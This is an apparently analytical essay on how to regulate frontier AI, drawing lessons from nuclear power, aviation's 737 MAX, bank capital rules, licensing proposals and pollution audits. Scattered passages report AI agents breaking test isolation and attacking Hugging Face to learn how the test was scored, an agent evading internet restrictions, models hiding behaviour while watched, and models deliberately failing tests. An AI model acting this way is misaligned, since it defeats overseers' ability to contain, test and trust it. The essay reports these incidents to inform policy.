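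Whether regulation does more good than harm depends largely on whether it works. Kokotajlo and another commenter, Matthew Barnett, weighed a one-year pause in AI development against the deaths that AI might have prevented, much as Jones's model weighs delay. Counting only people alive today, both assumed that a pause would have to reduce risk by 0.7 percentage points, the yearly death rate, to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo expected a well-timed pause to reduce risk by at least ten points. Barnett thought a reduction of 0.7 points was possible but was sceptical of the reasons people gave for expecting a pause to help.

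### What a clean record proves

The CFC ban is the best counterexample to Tabarrok's argument, because many of its benefits went to other countries and later generations. But scientists could measure whether the ozone layer was recovering. Regulators trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened have no similar measurement, only the number of years without one.

Suppose the probability of disaster in each trial is p, and n independent trials pass without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. For large n,

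p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If each trial is the release of a frontier model, and developers release 50 a year, that would take 600 years. Successive models also differ so much that the safety of one proves little about the next.

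When disasters are rare, a captured or incompetent regulator can look successful for a long time. Suppose a good regulator would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, while a captured one would leave it at 1%. The chance of a decade without a disaster would be 95% under the good regulator and 90% under the captured one. It would take nearly 600 years without a disaster for that record to be 20 times as likely under the good regulator as under the captured one.

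Legislators can also make the opposite mistake. After 20 quiet years, they may decide that an effective agency is a waste of money and cut its budget.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses, which are failures that could have led to much worse harm, happen often enough to provide some of the missing feedback. Suppose there are 20 serious near misses a year and one disaster every 200 years, and a new rule halves both rates. The regulator would expect ten near misses the next year. If the rule had done nothing, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be only about 1%. Officials could tell within a year or two that the rule was working, as long as companies reported honestly.

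People can learn a lot from a single incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

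A clean record can't provide details like these. Developers learned that agents could get around the barriers between them and then cooperate on something nobody had asked for. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, which showed that the company still had gaps to close.

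However, the news came late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A regulator that waits for companies to report incidents may therefore learn about them months later.

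Reporting duties, which California already has and several federal bills would add, should shorten that delay. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on a single definition, and recommends interpreting it in light of the law's purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. If "serious" covers only incidents that did real damage, companies can withhold the most useful near misses. Heavy penalties for every reported incident would also encourage them to look less carefully for incidents. The number of reports might then fall just when a regulator was doing its job badly.

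### When small accidents do not predict large ones

Near misses are a good guide to a catastrophe only if both have the same causes. The Hugging Face attack provided evidence about how well developers contain their agents, but almost none about whether a terrorist could use a model to make a virus. Improving the barriers between agents would not stop a terrorist from doing so.

New abilities can also appear suddenly. Kolt describes a model that failed completely at logic and maths questions until its developers trained it for longer, after which its answers were almost perfect. If a dangerous ability appeared this way, earlier models would have caused no near misses involving it, and its first use might cause a disaster.

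Loss of control is a further problem because AI systems may hide their behaviour. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's draft share prospectus warned that its models could "conceal or manipulate information". If a system behaved well only while people were watching, reports of trouble would fall as it got better at hiding its behaviour. Training a model not to misbehave in ways that testers have already noticed could also reduce reports.

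Even when near misses and disasters have the same causes, counting near misses shows whether the risk of disaster is rising or falling but not how large it is. Twenty break-ins a year could be consistent with a disaster every 20 years or every 2,000. To tell which, a regulator needs to know how break-ins lead to disasters. Trout notes that insurers already build causal models of hurricanes and terrorism instead of relying only on past claims.

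A regulator could use the same approach to test each safeguard separately. If a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 20, the combined probability is 1 in 8,000. Testing all three together would take about 24,000 trials without a disaster to show that the probability is below that level. Testing each safeguard separately would take about 60 trials without a failure to show that it fails less than one time in 20. The calculation doesn't hold if a single fault can defeat all three safeguards. This might happen if a developer uses several copies of a model to check one another's work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated even though OpenAI's test was supposed to keep them apart.

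## Nuclear power, aviation and banking as test cases

Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and banks have spent decades trying to prevent rare disasters. Japan's nuclear regulator was too lenient before the Fukushima accident, and keeping reactors closed afterwards probably caused deaths. American aviation officials let Boeing itself approve much of a new airliner, and two of the planes crashed within five months, although flying on American airlines remained extremely safe. Bank regulators went furthest in calculating how much safety is worth paying for, but their answer depends mostly on how long an economy takes to recover from a crisis.

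### Nuclear power before and after Fukushima

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a reactor. American reactors became far more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s, and people still dispute how much of the increase was the regulator's fault. Critics blame rules that changed while plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Others blame one-off designs, poor management and high interest rates.

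These causes are hard to separate because each makes the others worse. Suppose a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8% a year for a half-built plant, and a new rule stops work for two years. The company owes another $830 million in interest before it has paid for any change to the design. At 4%, the same delay would add about $410 million.

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia suggest that changing rules do not fully explain cost overruns. The NRC approved their construction and operation together in 2012, yet they cost more than twice the original estimate, and the company that designed them went bankrupt during construction. Strict quality standards may still have added to the cost.

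In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. A deadline limits delays but leaves officials less time to find a fault. By early December 2026 nobody had built and run a reactor under the new rules, so there was no evidence of their effect on construction costs or accidents.

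Japan's regulator made the opposite mistake. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the Fukushima Daiichi reactors, and three of them melted down. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators had not made TEPCO fix the problem.

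The commission also described how power companies had lobbied against stricter rules. The case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most alleged cases, because the regulator had a clear duty to protect the public and knew about the danger, and the industry had worked to prevent action.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating and power companies burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people used less energy as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), went further and concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident.

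In a research brief on the draft, Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the Fukushima evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130. Extending their results to the whole country, they estimated that deaths from higher electricity prices would probably exceed the combined total within four years. The abstract of the 2021 version leaves this comparison out. The comparison needs care because, on these figures, about nine in ten of the accident's deaths came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, though some evacuation was surely necessary.

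Closing reactors could only prevent later deaths, so the closures should be judged by how many they prevented. The brief's estimate amounts to about 340 deaths a year from higher electricity prices. If another accident would have killed as many people as the first, the closures saved lives on balance only if running the reactors carried more than a one-in-four chance of such an accident each year. For an accident ten times as deadly, the break-even chance would be one in 40. Japan had run commercial reactors for about 45 years before Fukushima, so for the closures to break even, accidents would have had to be roughly as frequent as that one but ten times as deadly. This comparison leaves out contaminated land, which was a large part of the harm. It is also not an argument against a short closure to check other plants for the same weakness.

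Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. In a 2022 study, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost German society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost power and their pollution killed people. The closures also avoided some accident and waste costs, but even the highest estimates they found of those savings were far smaller.

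A captured regulator may therefore not serve its industry for long. Japan's power companies avoided the cost of some safety measures before 2011 and then lost the use of their reactors. If a lenient AI regulator allowed a serious accident, frightened politicians might likewise block useful models for years. The harm from such a ban would depend on what people used instead, just as the harm from closing reactors depended on the coal and gas burned in their place. Users might turn to foreign or openly published models with weaker safeguards.

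### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An American aircraft maker must show that a new design meets federal safety standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must confirm this before airlines can use the plane. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything, so it has delegated some of the work for more than 50 years. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives examine the company's own designs on the FAA's behalf.

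This arrangement, known as delegated certification, uses the knowledge of the people who understand a plane best. The FAA meant to delegate the review of well-understood and low-risk designs and to keep reviewing new or safety-critical ones itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how that division failed. Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's records.

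Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus plane and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training 737 MAX pilots in simulators. The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

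If each sensor independently failed on one flight in 100,000, software that acted only when both agreed would act on false readings at most once in 10 billion flights. The plane already had the second sensor, so the software could have provided this protection without adding another sensor.

Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing had no duty to report this test. Four of its authorised representatives knew the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

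In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who allowed this learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

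The last chance to prevent that crash came one day earlier, on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A faulty sensor set off MCAS, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. This was the kind of near miss that regulators hope to learn from, but the captain reported only several warnings after landing and did not mention the switches, so that information never reached the next crew. On 29 October 2018 that crew counteracted the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157.

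The FAA delegated a growing share of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's authorised representatives. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In Laffont and Tirole's theory of capture, a firm has to offer officials favours to keep them quiet, but Boeing already employed the people who were meant to report problems.

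The committee called this regulatory capture, and it had better evidence than most people who use the term. Boeing's minutes show an attempt to avoid scrutiny, and FAA managers overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. But Congress had also encouraged closer cooperation through a 2012 law that required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by one of its managers and a Boeing employee, and the changes that followed included expanded delegation.

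Some of the failure was due to mismanagement. The FAA offices responsible for MCAS communicated poorly with one another. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in late 2011 that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers to enforce the delegation rules. Stricter limits on Boeing's influence would not have fixed either problem.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over who represents it inside a company. The law kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff to do all the certification work itself.

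From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died on US airlines, which the FAA's acting head described in 2019 as one death in 90 million flights. That figure leaves out both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, so it is good evidence about how US airlines operate but weaker evidence that the FAA was approving designs properly. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but that accident concerned crowded airspace rather than the design of a new plane.

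Flying has stayed safe partly because of several layers of checks. Investigators recover flight recorders and publish what they find, pilots report problems, and foreign regulators can ground a plane even when the FAA hesitates. AI development has few equivalent checks. Delegated testing is the weakest part of the aviation system, and a government that delegated the testing of AI models without such checks would be copying that weakness.

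The 737 MAX also shows which tasks a regulator should keep. A developer that can decide whether its own model is new or an update has a reason to choose the label that brings fewer checks. The regulator can make that decision instead, and require companies to report alarming test results even when they think they have solved the problem. Both duties would need far fewer staff than repeating every test.

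### How much capital banks should hold

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before the people who lent to the bank lose anything. The capital ratio is this money divided by the bank's assets, with risky assets counted more heavily. A bank with a 7% ratio can lose $7 for every $100 of these weighted assets before its capital is gone. Regulators set a minimum ratio because a failing bank can bring down others and cause a recession that hurts people who never dealt with the bank.

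After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from many countries, proposed higher minimum requirements for banks' capital and liquidity. The committee's study, *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), estimated whether they were worth the cost. It multiplied the fall in the yearly probability of a crisis by the output lost in a crisis, and compared the result with the output lost each year because the requirements make borrowing more expensive.

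Researchers counted 24 or 34 banking crises in the committee's member countries over 25 years, depending on how they defined a crisis. On average across samples and definitions, a country has about a 4.5% chance of a crisis each year. In studies that assume the economy recovers fully, the typical crisis costs 19% of one year's output. The loss is much larger if output stays below its old path permanently. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a permanent 3% loss is equivalent to 21 times a one-year loss of 3%, or 63% of a year's output. A permanent 7.5% loss is equivalent to 158% of a year's output.

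To estimate the cost, the committee assumed that banks would pass the full cost of extra capital on to borrowers. Under that assumption, one more percentage point of capital raises interest rates on loans by 0.13 percentage points, which reduces output by about 0.09%. The table shows some of the results, with costs and net benefits as percentages of yearly output.

| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Yearly cost | Net benefit, full recovery | Net benefit, moderate lasting damage | Net benefit, large lasting damage |
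|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27 | **0.33** | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.87 | 5.23 |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.21 | **1.96** | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.92 | **5.90** |

The best capital ratio is the one beyond which another percentage point costs more than the benefit it brings. Raising the ratio from 10% to 11% lowers the chance of a crisis by 0.4 percentage points. If a crisis costs 19% of output, that reduction is worth about 0.08% of output a year, slightly less than the 0.09% it costs, so the best ratio is 10%. If a crisis costs 63% of output, the same increase is worth about 0.25% a year, and the best ratio rises to 13%. If crises do large and lasting damage, the net benefit is still rising at 15%, the highest ratio in the table.

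The committee said its study did not identify a particular minimum. It also gave less weight to the last column, because a long slump after a crisis may have other causes, such as a productivity slowdown that helped cause the crisis.

A regulator who doesn't know which column is right can still compare the possible mistakes. Choosing a capital ratio of 10% when the damage is large and lasting gives up 1.2% of output a year compared with choosing 15%, while choosing 15% when the economy would have recovered fully gives up only 0.25% compared with choosing 10%. A ratio of 13% is at most 0.2% below the best figure in any column. Leaning towards strictness makes sense here, but only because extra capital costs little. In the most pessimistic of the committee's models, each extra point costs 0.35% of output, and the best ratios fall to 7%, 10% and 12%.

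Some of the committee's choices understated the value of capital. The committee assumed that better-capitalised banks would not make crises milder, because the evidence came from only ten crises and was too weak to use. It also made no allowance for people's dislike of large losses. Other choices may have overstated the value of capital. If stricter rules push risky lending from banks to less regulated firms, the chance of a crisis will fall by less than the table shows.

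Later studies broadly support higher capital but disagree on how much. *Basel III* (Angelini, Clerc and colleagues, 2015) found that the new standards cost considerably less than the committee's own estimate of their benefits, which the study did not test. Bank of England staff suggested a range of 10% to 14% in 2015, while economists at the Federal Reserve suggested roughly 13% to 26% in 2017. The studies measure capital in slightly different ways, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about crises and their costs.

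Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes adapting the bank rules to AI systems that developers use internally. A model's risk score would be

C × A × R,

where C is the effective computing power used to train it, A is how independently it can act, and R is how many other systems and users it can affect. A and R run from zero to one. If a developer connected a model to enough systems to raise R from 0.4 to 0.8, its score would double. Higher scores would bring more testing and tighter limits on the model's access to tools and networks, much as riskier assets require more capital. The requirements would also tighten when AI abilities were improving quickly, as some capital requirements do during a lending boom.

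Mehta's proposal is structured like the bank rules but lacks the evidence behind them. The Basel Committee could estimate how much another point of capital lowers the chance of a crisis, but nobody can yet say how much another round of testing lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. The score also fails to measure some increases in danger, because A and R compare each model with the most independent and most widely used ones so far. If all developers' models became more independent at the same rate, A would stay the same even though the danger had grown.

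### Where AI differs

The three industries vary in ways that affect how well their methods would work for frontier AI.

| | Chances to learn | Undoing a mistake | Who bears the worst harm | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Severe accidents are decades apart | Regulators can close a reactor, but contamination lasts | People living nearby | A few operators in most countries |
| **Aviation** | Millions of flights a year and detailed crash records | Regulators can ground a fleet within days | Mostly passengers and crew | Two dominant makers of large airliners |
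| **Banking** | One crisis every 20 to 25 years in each country | Governments can rescue banks, but lost output may not return | Much of the population | Thousands of banks |
| **Frontier AI** | Frequent near misses, but no catastrophe so far | Developers can switch off a model on their own servers, but not a stolen or published copy | Mostly outsiders | A handful of developers |

Aviation has the best safety record of the three industries, and Amodei and others recommend it as the model for AI. But it is also the easiest to regulate, because airlines lose customers after a crash and regulators get new data every day. Similar rules should work well for AI failures that are common and mainly hurt a developer's own customers. For a catastrophe that hurts outsiders, AI is more like nuclear power, where regulators had few accidents to learn from and went from leniency to prohibition.

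Banking is the best guide to failures that spread. One bank's collapse can weaken others that hold similar assets. Mehta points out that a trick that gets around one developer's safeguards may similarly work on similar systems at other companies. A regulator that examined each developer separately could miss this shared weakness. But because there are only a handful of developers, the regulator could warn all of them on the same day, which would be much harder with thousands of banks.

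Some features of AI have no close parallel in any of these industries. A thief could copy an AI model over the internet, but not a reactor or an airliner. Mehta also cites research in which AI models recognised a test and deliberately did badly on it, which an aircraft cannot do. If a model can hide a dangerous ability in this way, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an aircraft.

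AI also changes much faster than aircraft or banking. The 737 MAX was the twelfth revision of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the part that failed was one of its few new ones. The Basel Committee could draw on 25 years of crises because banks in 2007 still worked much as they had in 1985. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so Mehta would base requirements on data from the last few weeks or quarters instead of the several years of a banking cycle. The FAA took four years to fully implement its current delegation programme, and a frontier developer could replace its best model several times in that period.

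## Licensing and the power to stop a model before release

Airliners and medicines need a license before they can be sold, so a new product stays off the market if the agency does nothing. If the government has only a power to suspend sales, a company can sell its product until officials act. Proposals for frontier AI differ on which of these powers a government should have, and some would give it neither.

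### What a veto adds to testing

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for compulsory testing combined with a veto, and explain why the two work better together. A regulator that can refuse permission can insist on proper tests, and the results give it grounds for its decision. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more. A company that will soon need approval for another product also has good reason not to mislead the regulator, and this incentive should be strong for frontier developers because they release new models so often.

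The United States took more than half a century to build this system for medicines. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market but not block them before sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s and further amendments in 1962, as methods for running clinical trials improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. They also acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

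### Licences for jobs

Economists have studied licences mostly in ordinary occupations. Some American states require a licence for jobs that others don't, and Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas used these differences in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023) to estimate how licensing affects workers and customers. Licensing raised wages but reduced employment. Customers valued the licensed service more, but not by enough to cover its higher price. Higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost to workers of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the benefit that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%.

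Guha and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether licensing improves service. Some studies found better service after licensing began in previously unregulated health occupations, while others found that stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller improvements.

Findings on occupational licensing are a poor guide to a licence for frontier AI. Occupational licences do harm by making thousands of people pay for training and by keeping others out of the job. Only about five companies build frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and all of them already employ experts. The worst AI harms would also fall on outsiders, whereas a bad haircut hurts only the customer, who can go elsewhere next time.

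Drugs are a closer comparison, since few companies can afford to develop them. One study that Guha and colleagues cite puts the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. But companies would do some of that research even without a regulator, so the figure overstates the barrier the licence creates.

### The argument in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to license powerful AI models. Markus Anderljung and co-authors made the case in more detail that July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They suggested that developers might need a licence to release a model widely if it posed a severe enough risk to the public, and perhaps another to develop it, since someone could steal it before release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued against licensing a month earlier in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They expected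 training to become too cheap for anyone to police, and feared that licences would leave the public dependent on a few companies. Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could run such a system. They pointed out that crash tests work because engineers know how people use cars, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

Three years later, a handful of companies still build the most advanced models, so supervising them looks more practical than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But they were right that capable models would spread, since openly published models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

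### What governments and companies now propose

| Law or proposal | What developers must do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing, but they may give the government access for up to 30 days | None |
| OpenAI's framework, June 2026 | Submit to a government evaluation before release | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Test for four harms, publish reports and hire an outside evaluator | An agency could seek to stop new releases or restrict models in use |
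| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Assess risks before training, internal use and release | Regulators could block any of the three |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Pause advanced development until federal rules exist | A permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI |

President Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. In its opening section, the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order's 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and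 some in the industry wanted 14. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

OpenAI published its framework the same day. It would require evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the framework would also override state AI laws before there are federal tests to replace them.

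Anthropic would let an agency act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its outside evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It presents this as a set of options, one of which would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. In November Amodei went further and asked for regulators to be able to stop a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* recounts. He gives no values for the thresholds.

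Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei recommends. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI complains that the only federal bill the company has promoted is an industry draft from October. By his account, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. That power would be close to an emergency suspension power and much narrower than the aviation model Amodei favors.

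The EU has had a stronger power since August 2026. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious risk or take a general-purpose model off the market. It can fine a company that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so this too is a power to suspend.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal, would regulate AI without a government veto over releases. It would require the biggest spenders on AI research to disclose how they handle risks, leave compensation to the courts, and bar several kinds of state AI law for three years. In TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June executive order but said the government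 must be able to block models that threaten national security.

### Whom to cover and when to review

Anyone designing a licence has to decide whom it covers, what triggers a review, what the developer must show, who bears the burden of proof, and how a refusal ends.

Anthropic proposes covering developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $200 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget would be exempt, no matter how dangerous its model was. Covering more developers would reduce the risk of false approvals, but it could also lead to false refusals and discourage developers from starting some projects.

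A threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fall below Anthropic's threshold in just over two years. Anthropic accepts this could happen and suggests a threshold based on abilities may make sense later. Tail risk is a reason to add an ability-based threshold early for a few abilities, such as designing a dangerous virus, but not to license every AI product.

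The June order already selects models by their abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that models qualify based on a classified benchmark, with the threshold set by the National Security Agency. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models specifically for the test, but it also makes favouritism harder to detect. In WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns that such vague criteria could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

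The trigger for a new review matters because developers often change their models. If a developer updates a model 20 times a year and each update needs a 30-day review, the reviews add up to 600 days. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks says the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to each new version.

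Small changes can add up. Ten updates that each improve a dangerous ability by 5% improve it by 63% in total. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one it reviewed, rather than with the one just before it. The FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, and it has begun to approve some planned updates in advance, within agreed limits, which can avoid needless reviews. An AI regulator could likewise let developers fix faults without a new review, and require one only when a dangerous ability passes a set level or a developer weakens its safeguards.

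### What to show, and who loses when nobody knows

If a law required developers to prove a model safe before they could get a licence, it would amount to a ban, because no developer could run enough failure-free trials to rule out a very rare disaster.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, conclude that judging models one at a time is bound to fail. Common Dreams reports their argument that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one against a licence that means something narrower, for example that the model could not complete certain dangerous tasks and that its safeguards survived a month of expert attacks.

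Even a narrow licence would miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release, and doubts that compulsory tests would constrain them much.

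## Audits and who checks, pays and sees

Whether a compulsory test restrains a developer depends partly on who carries it out. An auditor who needs the developer's business has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in India and decades of American financial data suggest that this incentive affects audits, and that auditors report more honestly when the company being audited doesn't choose them or when someone else rechecks their work. Outside checks on frontier developers are becoming more common, but in the best-known ones the company still chooses the auditor.

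### Why a paid auditor leans towards the client

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep the client for another five years. If an unfavourable report brings a 60% chance of dismissal, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a false report has a 2% chance of discovery, and discovery would cost $50 million in fines and lost business, dishonesty costs only $1 million. In general, an auditor gains by softening the report if

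(chance of dismissal) × (future profit from the client) > (chance of discovery) × (loss if discovered).

A regulator can change either side of this inequality. If the company cannot dismiss its auditor, the left-hand side falls to zero. If someone rechecks one report in five and always detects when a rechecked report is false, the right-hand side rises to $10 million.

A company can get a flawed plan approved by an honest auditor, because experts disagree about hard cases and the company can look for one who already agrees with it. Suppose three honest auditors each have a 30% chance of clearing a flawed safety plan. If their judgements are independent, a company that can sound out all three before hiring has a 66% chance of finding at least one who will clear it.

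Auditors may also be biased without knowing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed what they said. Penalties for lying would do little to correct an auditor who believes a biased report is true.

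### The experiment in Gujarat

The written rules for pollution audits in Gujarat looked strict. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an annual report from a certified auditor, who visited three times a year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. A plant that submitted no report risked losing its water and electricity.

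But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in two cities and randomly chose 233 of them for a reform with four parts:

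1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

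Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Before the reform, the gap between audit reports and actual pollution was especially wide for particulates in smoke. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but standard audits cited only 7%.

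Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher readings at the reformed plants, so the reform changed how firms reported, not just which firms did the audits. The difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since a firm would have had trouble switching off an unconscious bias at only some plants.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although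 Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Honest audits changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

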